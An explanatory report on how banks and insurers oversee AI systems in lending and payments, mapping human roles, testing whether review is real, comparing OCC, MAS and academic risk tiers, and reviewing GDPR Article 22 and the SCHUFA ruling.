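# Human oversight of AI in financial decisions: mapping roles, analysing gaps and testing whether review is real

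## What is human oversight of an AI system in finance, and what makes it real or nominal?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and step in when its output is wrong or harmful. In finance, AI systems estimate whether a borrower will repay, price insurance, flag card payments as possible fraud, screen customers for money laundering and place trades. Some only advise an employee, while others approve loans, block payments or buy securities without waiting for anyone to confirm.

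Banks and insurers often tell customers and regulators that a person reviews the output of their AI systems, but even a person who is present at every decision may have no practical way of noticing a bad one. Oversight is effective, or real, when people detect and correct wrong or harmful outputs often enough to reduce harm. It is nominal when people are involved on paper but have no real prospect of changing a wrong outcome.

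### One loan application

In an invented case, a self-employed electrician asks a bank for €12,000 to buy a van. The bank's software collects her income from an accounting feed and her repayment history from a credit bureau, a company that records how people repay debts. The feed has mistakenly recorded one quarter's income as her income for the whole year. A model uses these data to calculate a score, here a 9% chance that she will default within a year. With the correct income, the score would have been 3%.

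Under the bank's rules, a score below 4% produces a recommendation to approve, a score above 8% produces a recommendation to decline, and a loan officer decides the cases in between. An officer must also confirm each decline. The officer confirms this one, the bank sends the letter, and the electrician can appeal.

People can act at every stage of this, though with different reach. Before she applied, managers had already chosen the data sources and set the 4% and 8% lines. When the data arrive, an employee can compare the income field with her tax return. Nobody recalculates the score by hand, but the officer can correct an input and run the model again. He can then accept the system's recommendation or override it by deciding differently. A supervisor can hold the letter before it goes out. If she appeals, a different employee can re-examine the file. Months later, an analyst who notices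 that the bank is turning down unusually many self-employed applicants can trace the fault and repair the feed. That helps later applicants, but it helps her only if someone reopens her case.

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar at the German computer science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, includes a similar list by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg. The list ranges from approving the system's output to examining a result after someone has contested it. She adds that people may review every output or only samples, and that review may be compulsory or happen only if the person affected requests it. The electrician has no reason to suspect the income feed, so a review that depends on her request may never happen.

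The stage at which a person checks also matters, because the mistake is easy to see in the income field and very hard to see in a percentage. Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority, which writes rules for EU banks, said in May 2026 that people should check AI-based credit assessments at numerous points, not only at the end of a long chain of AI processes (The Business Times, *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*).

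### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in such a process. With a human in the loop, a decision does not take effect until a person has acted on it, as with the electrician's decline. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. For example, the same bank might send out approvals automatically at six each evening but let a credit manager pull any of them before then. With the human out of the loop, nobody can step in before the decision takes effect, as when a fraud filter blocks a card payment at the till.

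The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are imprecise, and computer scientists and lawyers use them differently. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose asking instead whether there would have been a decision without the person. If not, the person is necessary to the decision, a role they compare to a gate. If the decision would have been made anyway, but the person could have prevented or changed it, the role is corrective, and they compare it to a switch.

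A long-used scale of automation illustrates the difference. At its fifth level, the computer carries out a suggestion only if a human approves it. At the sixth, the computer goes ahead unless a human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. If the loan officer is off sick, files pile up under the fifth level, while under the sixth the letters go out unchecked.

This account makes some awkward cases easier to classify. A mandatory signature is a gate even if it has become routine. A manager who reviews the day's decisions in one batch can still correct each one, provided that the bank releases them only after the review. The label applies to a decision, not to a product or a firm, so the electrician's bank has people in the loop for declines and on the loop for approvals.

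The fraud filter is harder to classify. Baum and Laux discuss a car's emergency brake, which works too fast for anyone to correct it, although a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. They count setting such limits in advance and periodically reviewing the logs as more distant forms of being on the loop. By that standard the filter has people on the loop, since staff set its limits and study its results. Neither form helps the customer at the till, so it seems more useful to say that people are out of the loop for the single payment and to describe separately what they do before and after it.

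A firm that says its staff are "on the loop" should therefore be able to say when they can step in. Alain Otaegui, a policy expert at the European Banking Authority, told the same reporters that banks may already automate fraud detection and customer identity checks to a high degree, but must keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". That could mean a person who can stop a transaction, or one who only reads a report afterwards.

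### In the loop without overseeing anything

An approval gate guarantees only that someone acts, and a click is enough to satisfy it. Suppose a loan officer has two hundred declines in his queue and clicks "confirm" on each. He is in the loop in the strictest sense, because each decline needed his click, but the bank would have made the same decisions if a short script had confirmed them automatically.

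Baum and Laux conclude that such a person is not an overseer. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the process and in a position to intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks that the AI system creates. They also hold that oversight is by definition an on-the-loop role, because someone working as part of a process is not, in that role, supervising it from outside.

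That further step is debatable. An officer who reads the tax return, spots the fault and overrides the decline has surely overseen the model in any sense that matters to a bank or an applicant. Baum and Laux would reply that the officer held two roles at once. Their account allows this, though they warn that combining the roles invites conflicts of interest and automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. Whether the officer held one role or two, a log showing that a person approved every decision is not evidence that anyone checked any of them.

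*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the organisation in a similar way. Its "task layer" contains the work itself, which here means the model, the officer who uses it to decide loans, and the bank's procedures. The "oversight layer" contains the people who watch all three. In a bank these might be a credit manager who can hold back a letter, an analyst who tracks decline rates over months, and a compliance officer who can demand that the developers retrain the model. One person can work in both layers, and in a small lender that may be unavoidable. Baum and Laux suggest that someone who is structurally independent and further from the individual decisions can then supply the distance that the front-line officer lacks.

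Gaube and colleagues also give the working definition from the Dagstuhl seminar, which describes human oversight as a deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. Software may support them, and the work is often spread across an organisation. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

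In a bank, the word "deliberate" excludes an employee whose desk the files merely pass through, since someone has to assign the oversight role and train a person for it. The definition's last clause makes effectiveness depend on a result, so a well-documented review that catches nothing is not effective.

Gaube and colleagues list three goals for oversight, which differ in ambition: handover, in which a person takes over where the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence; error detection; and synergy, in which person and system together do better than either alone. The electrician's bank practises a kind of handover when it refers applications with middling scores to an officer, and it asks for error detection when it requires the officer to confirm declines. Synergy would also require the officer to leave sound recommendations alone, because a mistaken override harms somebody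 too.

### Four conditions, applied to a loan officer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed account of what the officer would need in order to catch the electrician's case. The paper, written by computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, takes risk mitigation to be the main purpose of oversight and argues that a person is effective at it if and only if four conditions hold.

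The officer needs causal power, meaning the ability to make a relevant difference. If he clicks "override", the decline letter must not go out. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that by default ignores what the person does. A bank creates a pseudo-option if its central credit team reinstates the model's recommendation after every override without reading the officer's note. An override that leads to an awkward conversation for the officer is still a real option, though an unattractive one.

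The second condition is epistemic access, which means knowing enough to see that something is wrong and how to correct it. If the reviewer's screen shows only "decline, 9%", he cannot find the missing income. If it shows the income field next to the tax return, he has a fair chance, even if he doesn't know how the model works. Sterz and colleagues ask for sufficient knowledge, not perfect knowledge. The order in which he sees the information also matters, because reading the score first can anchor his judgement and draw his attention to facts that agree with it. One remedy they discuss is to show him the system's output only after he has reached his own judgement.

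Self-control concerns the officer's state while he works. He must be able to choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, as can a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops that give some feel for the problem. Specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about fifteen seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Four workshops are a small sample, and checking student answers differs from reviewing loan files, but an officer with two hundred declines to review in an afternoon would have little over a minute for each.

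Finally, he needs fitting intentions, which means he has to want to mitigate the risk, with due regard to everyone else's interests. A bonus for closing files works against this. A duty to explain himself may too, depending on how the bank sets it up. Sterz and colleagues think that accountability can make people more attentive, but that someone who must file a report after each override may stop overriding. An officer who acts out of ill will also fails this condition. If he overrides approvals for applicants of one ethnic group, he makes the outcomes worse even though he has power, knowledge and self-control.

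Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. If that is right, a bank cannot make the officer responsible for wrongful declines simply by naming him in a procedure, because without the tax return he does not meet all three. Gaube and colleagues call the outcome of such designs an illusion of human control, in which people have the responsibility but not the agency to prevent harm.

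The four conditions come from argument and a reading of earlier research, and no experiment has established that a person who meets all four will catch errors at any given rate. The agreement around them is also less independent than it looks, since Kevin Baum or Markus Langer contributed to every academic work named so far. The conditions also depend heavily on the word "sufficient", which Sterz and colleagues leave vague on purpose because different settings need different amounts of power and knowledge.

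The list works best for finding failures. If one condition is plainly missing, the oversight is nominal, and a bank can establish that without statistics. Appearing to meet all four conditions is much weaker evidence that the oversight is real, because an officer may do so and still overlook the faulty income figure. The bank could detect this only by counting the errors the officer catches and misses.

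### How common automated decisions are

The most detailed public count is in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers. The firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their AI use cases. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the system could make a range of decisions on its own but was designed to have human oversight of critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of use cases were fully autonomous.

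Those figures are from November 2024 and are now out of date. They also count use cases rather than decisions, and a single use case, such as a fraud filter, may handle more decisions in a day than a lending department does in a year. The 2% therefore doesn't show how many customer outcomes were reached without a person involved. The firms also didn't have to show that the oversight in their designs took place.

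The two authorities published a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 86% of the survey's 196 respondents used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, although the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions had changed. Most of the detailed findings are based on 105 firms that gave fuller responses. Of those firms, 80% had deployed AI agents, which are systems that can carry out a series of actions towards a goal. They used them mostly to support decisions that people made and executed.

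Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. The 2% figure from 2024 is a share of use cases, while this one is a share of firms, so comparing them does not show whether autonomy has changed.

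Worldwide figures are rougher. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 81% of surveyed financial firms are adopting AI at some level, with 40% at an advanced stage. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) states that 52% are already experimenting with agents. These figures don't show who makes the final decision.

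Reviewers may not know enough about the AI they oversee. In 2024, 46% of firms said they only partially understood the AI technologies they used, while 34% said they understood them completely. The Bank of England attributed the gaps in understanding largely to models from outside suppliers. Firms' reliance on suppliers has since grown. According to Lewis Silkin, third parties now provide 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those that firms rated as highly material. Loan officers do not need to understand a model's internals, but they do need someone in the bank who can tell them which of its outputs to distrust.

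## How does an organisation establish what role an AI system plays in a decision?

A bank can tell its loan officers which outputs to distrust only if it knows which systems produce them and what happens to each output. Finding this out is called role mapping. For each AI system, the bank establishes how far the system determines a decision and how much depends on that decision. Much of this work is watching how employees use the system, because policies and suppliers' brochures describe its intended role, which may differ from its actual one.

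Take an invented lender, Norbury Bank, which offers current accounts and receives about 1,000 loan applications a month. It uses three AI systems:

- System A, a language model, drafts credit memoranda, the documents that set out the case for and against a loan.
- System B, a statistical model, recommends approval or refusal, and a loan officer signs each decision.
- System C, an AI agent, looks at payments that the fraud filter has put on hold and releases the ones it classifies as genuine.

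In its policy, Norbury labels the drafting tool "supportive", the scoring model "critical" and the release agent "autonomous". Even together, these labels don't specify who decides what, though each sounds reasonable.

### Finding the systems

Role mapping starts with an inventory, which should list uses of AI rather than products. *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (The Legal 500, 2026) points out that a single vendor platform may score borrowers, summarise their documents and carry out tasks across other software. Listing that platform as one entry would hide three different roles.

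Two regulators have described what an inventory entry might contain. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. The title of the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is the term that American federal agencies now use for artificial intelligence. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC envisages an inventory that links each use to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and fallback arrangements. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, asked for much the same information in guidelines published on 7 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that these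 details include approved modes of use, training data and the people accountable, and that firms must have their inventories ready by October 2027.

The OCC also suggests that a bank state each system's purpose in testable terms. For Norbury's release agent, "May release holds on payments of up to €2,000; may not change a customer's payment limits" is a better entry than "Assists the fraud team", because an auditor can search the logs for breaches.

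Purchasing records will show most of the systems that a bank knowingly bought, but they are much less useful for finding AI that arrives inside other products. Arnold & Porter's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For Bank Use Of "Super Intelligence"* (2026) relays the OCC's warning that vendors may add AI features to products a bank already uses, or change the models behind them. Norbury got its drafting tool this way when a "Draft memo" button appeared one Monday in document software it had used for years. A vendor may also rent its model from another company that the bank has no contract with and may not know is involved. The National Law Review calls these "nested" arrangements and notes that the bank remains accountable for them.

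Employees may also use AI tools that nobody approved. If an officer pastes a borrower's accounts into a public chatbot and copies the answer into the file, no contract or invoice will show that the chatbot was used. Network logs and expense claims may give some clues, but asking employees will probably reveal more, provided that the bank promises not to punish them for answering.

### Following an output to a decision

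For each use, the person doing the mapping follows the output until it changes something for a customer or for the bank. Norbury's policy says only that the scoring model's recommendation goes to the officer's screen. A risk analyst who sits beside an officer for a morning finds two other effects, neither of which the officer's signature covers. The recommendation puts the applicant in an interest-rate band, which the officer can't alter. It also sorts the queue so that officers see the likely refusals last, late in the day.

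It also helps to work backwards from finished decisions. If the analyst takes twenty completed loan files and lists every system involved in each one, she may find tools that the inventory would not have led her to.

For each decision she then records who can change the outcome, by what action and until when. The last item is the one that firms most easily leave out. Norbury's description of the release agent mentions "human monitoring", and a fraud analyst does read a log of its releases, which refreshes every 15 minutes. An instant payment leaves the bank within seconds. The fraud analyst can switch the agent off and protect the next customer, but he can't recall the payment he is reading about. The finished entries might look like this:

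| System | What its output feeds | Who can change the outcome, and until when |
|---|---|---|
| A: drafts memoranda | Credit committee's vote on loans above €100,000 | Officer edits the draft before the meeting; committee asks for the full file |
| B: recommends approval or refusal | Officer's decision, interest-rate band, order of the queue | Officer overrides before the letter goes out, but can't change the rate band |
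| C: releases fraud holds | Payment to the recipient | Nobody, once an instant payment has left; a fraud analyst can stop later releases |

### Two scales, not three boxes

The informal labels "supportive", "autonomous" and "critical" describe two different things, but Norbury's policy treats them as alternatives. "Supportive" and "autonomous" lie towards opposite ends of a scale of how far a system decides by itself. This scale runs from systems that only supply information, through those with a person in the loop and then on the loop, to those with a person out of the loop at the autonomous end. "Critical" belongs on a separate scale of how serious the system's failure would be.

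A supportive system can therefore be critical. For example, a bank might use a model to rank its money-laundering alerts while investigators make every decision about them. If the model ranks a real case of laundering so low that nobody reaches it, the investigators will miss it despite having the authority to act on it. An autonomous system can also be harmless, such as a program that chooses what time to send customers payment reminders. The OCC similarly notes that a simple rules-based agent that may initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

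Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, break the consequences down into how severe the harm would be, how probable it is, and whether someone would detect the error before it does damage. Detection is a particular problem in credit because Norbury finds out when a borrower doesn't repay, but normally never learns that an applicant it refused would have repaid. A model that refuses too many good applicants can therefore look accurate for years.

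The number of people one fault affects also matters. Norbury's filter holds about 100 payments a day, averaging €900. A faulty update that made the agent release all of them would send out €90,000 in a day, part of it to criminals. The sum is small for a bank but may be ruinous for one of the customers, so it makes sense to rate the harm to the bank and to customers separately.

### What would happen without the output, or with the opposite one?

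So far the map shows what people can change, which may differ from what they do change. Suppose Norbury's officers followed the scoring model's recommendation in 990 of last month's 1,000 applications. They may have signed whatever appeared on the screen, in which case the model in effect made the decisions. Or they may have read every file and agreed because most applications are easy. Either could produce 99% agreement, so Norbury can't tell from the override log which happened.

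A more informative question is how often the outcome would differ if the bank withheld the model's output, or reversed it.

Norbury can test the effect of withholding the recommendation by asking officers to decide a random sample of applications without seeing it, then comparing their decisions with it. When officers see the recommendation, they depart from it in 1% of cases. Suppose they depart from it in 2% of cases when they don't see it. Showing it then changes at least 1% of outcomes (the difference) and at most 3% (the sum, if the departures occur in different cases). If they instead depart from it in 20% of the cases where they don't see it, the range is 19% to 21%, so about one applicant in five would get a different answer because the officer saw the recommendation. These calculations assume that the sample resembles the other applications and is large enough for chance to have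 little effect.

If the model has a large effect on officers' decisions, "supportive" is a misleading description of its role. The effect may still be beneficial, since the model may be helping officers avoid mistakes.

A harsher test is to reverse the model's recommendations, showing officers "approve" where the model recommended refusal, and vice versa. Norbury can run this test on copies of closed files, so that no real applicant receives a reversed decision. If officers reject most of the reversed recommendations, they are using their own judgement, but if they accept 70% of them, the recommendation is largely determining the decision.

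The two tests can give different results. Officers who agree with the model in 98% of blind cases can evidently judge files without it, yet they might accept most reversed recommendations because they stop reading closely once they see an answer. The model's presence would then hardly matter when it was right, but most of its mistakes would go through. The reversal test seems more important for mapping the system's role, because a bank needs oversight for when the system is wrong. Its result is still only an approximation, since officers may take less care over a file they know is closed, or more care if they notice a few absurd recommendations.

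The test needs some adapting for the other two systems. Reversing the release agent's output always changes the immediate outcome, because a payment it would have released stays on hold. The drafting tool doesn't produce a yes or no to reverse, so Norbury could instead give its credit committee two drafts with the same facts, one that opens with the borrower's strong sales and one that opens with her debts. If the votes differ, the tool influences lending decisions even though it never recommends anything.

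European law has moved in a similar direction. In its SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court looked at how strongly lenders draw on a credit score.

### Three published ways of rating a system

A bank with hundreds of AI uses cannot run such tests on all of them, so it needs a quicker way to decide which to examine first. The OCC, MAS, and Kandikatla and Radeljić each offer one.

The OCC's method scores each use on seven factors, which Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists as the consequences of the decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. Explainability here means whether someone can trace an output to reasons good enough for legal purposes, such as the notice an American lender must send after refusing credit. Provenance means where the system came from, including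 whether the bank built or bought it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) also lists the scope of a system's permissions and its dependence on other systems.

The scores lead to one of four tiers. Tier 4, the lowest, is for uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Tier 1, "Critical", covers partly or fully autonomous systems with a high impact on consumers or finances. The OCC's own examples, which The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) quotes, put "real-time credit decisioning" in Tier 1 and "SI-assisted underwriting" in Tier 2, "High". (SI stands for super intelligence.)

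The OCC's framework is illustrative and prescribes no formula for turning the seven scores into a tier, so two examiners could place the same system in different tiers. The OCC also tells examiners that it doesn't expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves, although a bank would be unwise to ignore how its examiner may think.

In the draft guidelines it put out for consultation in November 2025, MAS asked firms to rate each use of AI by its impact, the complexity of the AI and the firm's reliance on it. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, "reliance on AI for the final decision" also helps to determine how much explanation a system needs under the draft. The Straits Times' report on the final guidelines lists the consequences of poor performance and "the extent of autonomy granted" among the factors that firms should consider.

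Those two phrases can lead to different ratings. A bank grants autonomy when it designs a process, whereas reliance depends on what people do once the process is running. Norbury has granted its scoring model no autonomy, since an officer signs every decision. But if the officers follow the model without thinking in 99% of cases, the bank relies on it almost completely. The factors in the newspaper's report are only examples, so a firm can count reliance as well, and it would be sensible to.

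Under the guidelines, basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential information, are sufficient where an AI system's poor performance is unlikely to materially harm the firm, its customers or other stakeholders. MAS's examples include drafting emails and summarising internal meeting notes. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting require more scrutiny.

Kandikatla and Radeljić's scheme is the simplest. It is a grid of model influence against decision consequence, adapted from an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices. Model influence is the weight the AI's output carries compared with other evidence. Influence and consequence can each be low, medium or high, and their combinations give five levels of risk: low, low-medium, medium, medium-high and high.

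Each step up in either rating raises the grid's combined level by one. This makes the grid easy to use, but a system with low influence over a high-consequence decision gets the same "medium" as a system that dominates a trivial one. A monthly look at the results may be enough for the trivial decision, but for the high-consequence one the bank has to make sure that the system's influence really is low. Norbury would do better to keep both ratings in its records and use the combined level only for setting priorities.

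### Where the schemes disagree

None of these publishers has rated Norbury, so the placements below apply their general descriptions to its three systems.

| System | OCC tiers | MAS guidelines | Kandikatla and Radeljić's grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: drafts memoranda | Probably Tier 2, as assisted underwriting | More than basic policies, since the draft feeds a credit decision | Medium to high, depending on how much the draft sways the committee |
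| B: recommends approval or refusal | Tier 2 if the officer really decides; otherwise close to Tier 1 | Stringent scrutiny, as credit decisioning | High |
| C: releases fraud holds | Probably Tier 1 | Rises with the harm from a wrong release and the autonomy granted | High if graded on its action; monitoring is enough if graded as "fraud detection" |

The approaches differ most on the release agent. The National Law Review lists payment agents, real-time credit decisions and systems that release fraud holds as higher-consequence uses that may get closer attention from examiners. Kandikatla and Radeljić write that fraud detection may function acceptably with a human on the loop, while credit approval typically needs one in the loop. So the OCC's approach would probably rank the agent above the scoring model, and Kandikatla and Radeljić's would probably rank it below.

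Much of this comes from the word "fraud". Wrongly stopping a suspicious payment does limited harm, because the customer can call and have it released. Releasing a payment is much harder to undo. Someone who filled in the grid based on what Norbury's agent does, rather than the department it belongs to, would rate it high on influence and probably high on consequence. Considering reversibility as a separate factor, as the OCC does, would have drawn attention to the difference sooner.

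For the scoring model, human review has a different role in each scheme. Kandikatla and Radeljić rate the risk first and then choose the oversight. In their worked example on loan approvals, influence and consequence are both high, so they give a loan officer or risk manager final authority and the power to pause the system. Elsewhere, they assign credit approval to ordinary in-the-loop review, so they are inconsistent about how much oversight it needs. The OCC, by contrast, includes the degree of human oversight among the factors that may determine the classification, which is presumably why AI-assisted underwriting falls one tier below real-time credit decisions.

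Both approaches are defensible, but if a signature is enough to move a system from Tier 1 to the lower Tier 2, the OCC's gives banks a reason to add a person who signs everything. Steptoe's account refers to "meaningful human approval", which rules this out in principle, but someone still has to check whether the approval is meaningful. The reversal test is one way to do that. Until Norbury has run it, the cautious course is to rate the scoring model as if the officer weren't there.

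The schemes also differ in scope. The OCC says that its framework is more applicable to AI agents and to generative AI, which produces text or other content. For other models it refers to guidance on model risk management, which the OCC (2026) and two other federal agencies revised in April. Model risk management is how banks inventory, validate, monitor and limit the use of their models. In an American bank, that guidance rather than the framework would be the main reference for Norbury's scoring model, even though the model has the most direct effect on who gets a loan. Singapore's guidelines apply to all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

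The drafting tool is the hardest to place because both regulators use drafting as a standard example of low risk, but they mean emails and internal notes. A credit memorandum contains a borrower's finances, which rules out the OCC's Tier 4 as Jones Day describes it, and the committee relies on the memorandum when it votes. How high the tool should be placed depends on whether the officer rewrites the draft or forwards it unchanged. The analyst can check this by comparing a few dozen drafts with the final versions.

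Little evidence favours one scheme over another. The OCC calls its tiers illustrative, and Kandikatla and Radeljić apply their grid to three example scenarios, only one of them from finance. Nobody appears to have checked whether systems in a higher tier cause more harm. It seems safest to use the ratings to decide which systems to examine first, and to be suspicious of any rating that rests on a single generous assumption.

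### When the role changes

A map of an AI system's role can go out of date as the system's use changes. The Legal 500's article on corporate lending gives a hypothetical example. A bank buys a tool for financial spreading, which means copying figures from a borrower's accounts into a standard format. The tool starts to flag borrowers who are close to breaching their loan terms, and then it drafts parts of the credit memorandum. Managers come to rely on its alerts, and the bank's risk ratings begin to move with its output. The tool is now part of underwriting, but nobody has updated the credit policy, the model inventory or the validation programme.

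Nobody would see any single step in that story as the introduction of AI into lending decisions, so a rule that requires a new assessment only when the bank buys a new system would miss the change. Morrison Foerster describes a better trigger in the OCC's framework, under which a bank may assess each use before deployment and again whenever it changes materially. Steptoe notes that a change in an agent's authority, access to customer information or ability to execute transactions may alter its risk considerably even if the model stays the same. For example, an engineer at Norbury could raise the release agent's limit from €2,000 to €20,000 by changing one number in a settings file, which would make the largest payment the agent can wrongly release ten times as big.

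The OCC also suggests a fresh review before a use that a bank approved for internal research becomes customer-facing or "decision-relevant". Mayer Brown adds that activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. This strict standard is useful because results tend to look reasonable long after a tool's use has begun to drift from that purpose. Norbury's drafting tool, for example, might add the sentence "On balance, the application merits support" to its memoranda. The sentence may well be right, but it would turn a tool that summarises into one that recommends, so the committee should know that the tool wrote it.

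An AI system's role can change even when the software doesn't. If two of Norbury's six loan officers leave and the bank doesn't replace them, the other four each have 50% more files. They may start to accept recommendations that they would previously have checked. The scoring model then decides more than it did before, although its code, permissions and inventory entry are the same. The bank will notice only if it repeats the withholding and reversal tests from time to time, and it has good reason to do so after any large change in staffing or workload.

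## When does the law require a human to take part, and what counts as taking part?

Once a bank has mapped which systems shape which decisions, it can work out what the law requires for each one. None of the laws below requires a person to decide every loan application. Some restrict decisions in which no person took part, or let an applicant ask for a person to get involved afterwards. The EU's AI Act will also require that people be able to oversee certain systems while they run. A bank can comply with one of these laws and still break another.

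### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The oldest of the European rules is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right protects individuals, including a self-employed electrician, but not limited companies.

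The EU's data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition that binds the firm whether or not anyone objects, according to Bird & Bird's *Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Decision-Making and Profiling*. The EU's Court of Justice later took the same view. On this reading, the electrician would not have to invoke the article, even though it is worded as a "right". This makes a large practical difference, since few applicants know what software assessed them.

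The prohibition on solely automated decisions does not apply if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Bird & Bird note that the authorities want firms to interpret "necessary" narrowly. A lender that promises an answer within a minute, at any hour, has a stronger argument that its contracts need automation than a bank that only wants to spend less on loan officers.

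A firm that relies on contract or consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

The legal effect of human involvement therefore depends on when it happens. Article 22 doesn't apply if an officer takes a real part before the bank decides. If an employee looks at the case only after the applicant complains, the original decision was still automated, and the bank needed one of the three exceptions to make it.

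The authorities set a test for the first kind of involvement so that firms could not avoid the rule by having someone merely sign off on decisions. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), issued by the Article 29 Working Party, the group in which the authorities then cooperated, require oversight that is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* gives the standard example of failure, in which employees rubber-stamp profiles that a system has generated.

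The officer with two hundred declines in his queue arguably has authority and competence, but if he confirms whatever appears on his screen, he hasn't considered the relevant data. In law, the bank has then made two hundred solely automated decisions, even though his name is on each one. It needed an exception for all of them and owed every applicant a way to reach a person. It has probably arranged neither, because it believed the officer's click counted as human involvement.

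The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, issued more detailed guidance on 23 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use. Those unused factors are what matter in the electrician's case, because an officer who rechecks only the model's inputs, however carefully, will see the same wrong income figure. He has to look at the tax return to find the error.

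### When a credit score is itself the decision

For many loans, one company calculates the applicant's score and another decides whether to lend. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (the SCHUFA case) on 7 December 2023.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. The German authority declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating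 such a score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's credit score was itself an automated decision, even though SCHUFA only produces a probability and a bank decides what to do with it. A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making* reports that the Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The Court also held that the score had a significant effect on OQ. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding behind this, that an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases".

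Finally, the Court argued that a narrower reading would let companies circumvent Article 22. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could treat the score that determined the outcome as mere preparation and would owe OQ nothing under that article. The bank would owe her an explanation but couldn't give one, since SCHUFA keeps its method secret. The Court therefore held that a bureau takes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a third party "draws strongly" to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

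The judgment doesn't define what counts as relying "strongly" on a score. A lender that refuses everyone below a fixed score clearly relies on it strongly. One whose officers also read bank statements, and lend to a third of the applicants with low scores, probably doesn't. A lender like Norbury is harder to classify, because its officers nearly always agree with the model but might have refused the same people without a score. The withholding test described earlier would provide evidence on this. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that evidence, because the Court of Justice adopted the German court's findings on lenders' reliance on SCHUFA's scores and had no need to examine that reliance itself.

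Norbury also calculates its own scores, so one company is responsible for both the score and the refusal, and the gap that worried the Court doesn't arise in the same way. The question for Norbury is whether its officers take a real part in the decision. Even if they do, the broad meaning of "decision" may cause a problem with interest rates, because the model also places each applicant in a rate band that officers can't alter. An officer might read every file carefully and approve the loan, but have no influence on whether the borrower pays 6% or 11%. There is a good argument that setting the rate is then a solely automated decision, even though a human decided to approve the loan.

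### Courts and regulators on missing and symbolic reviewers

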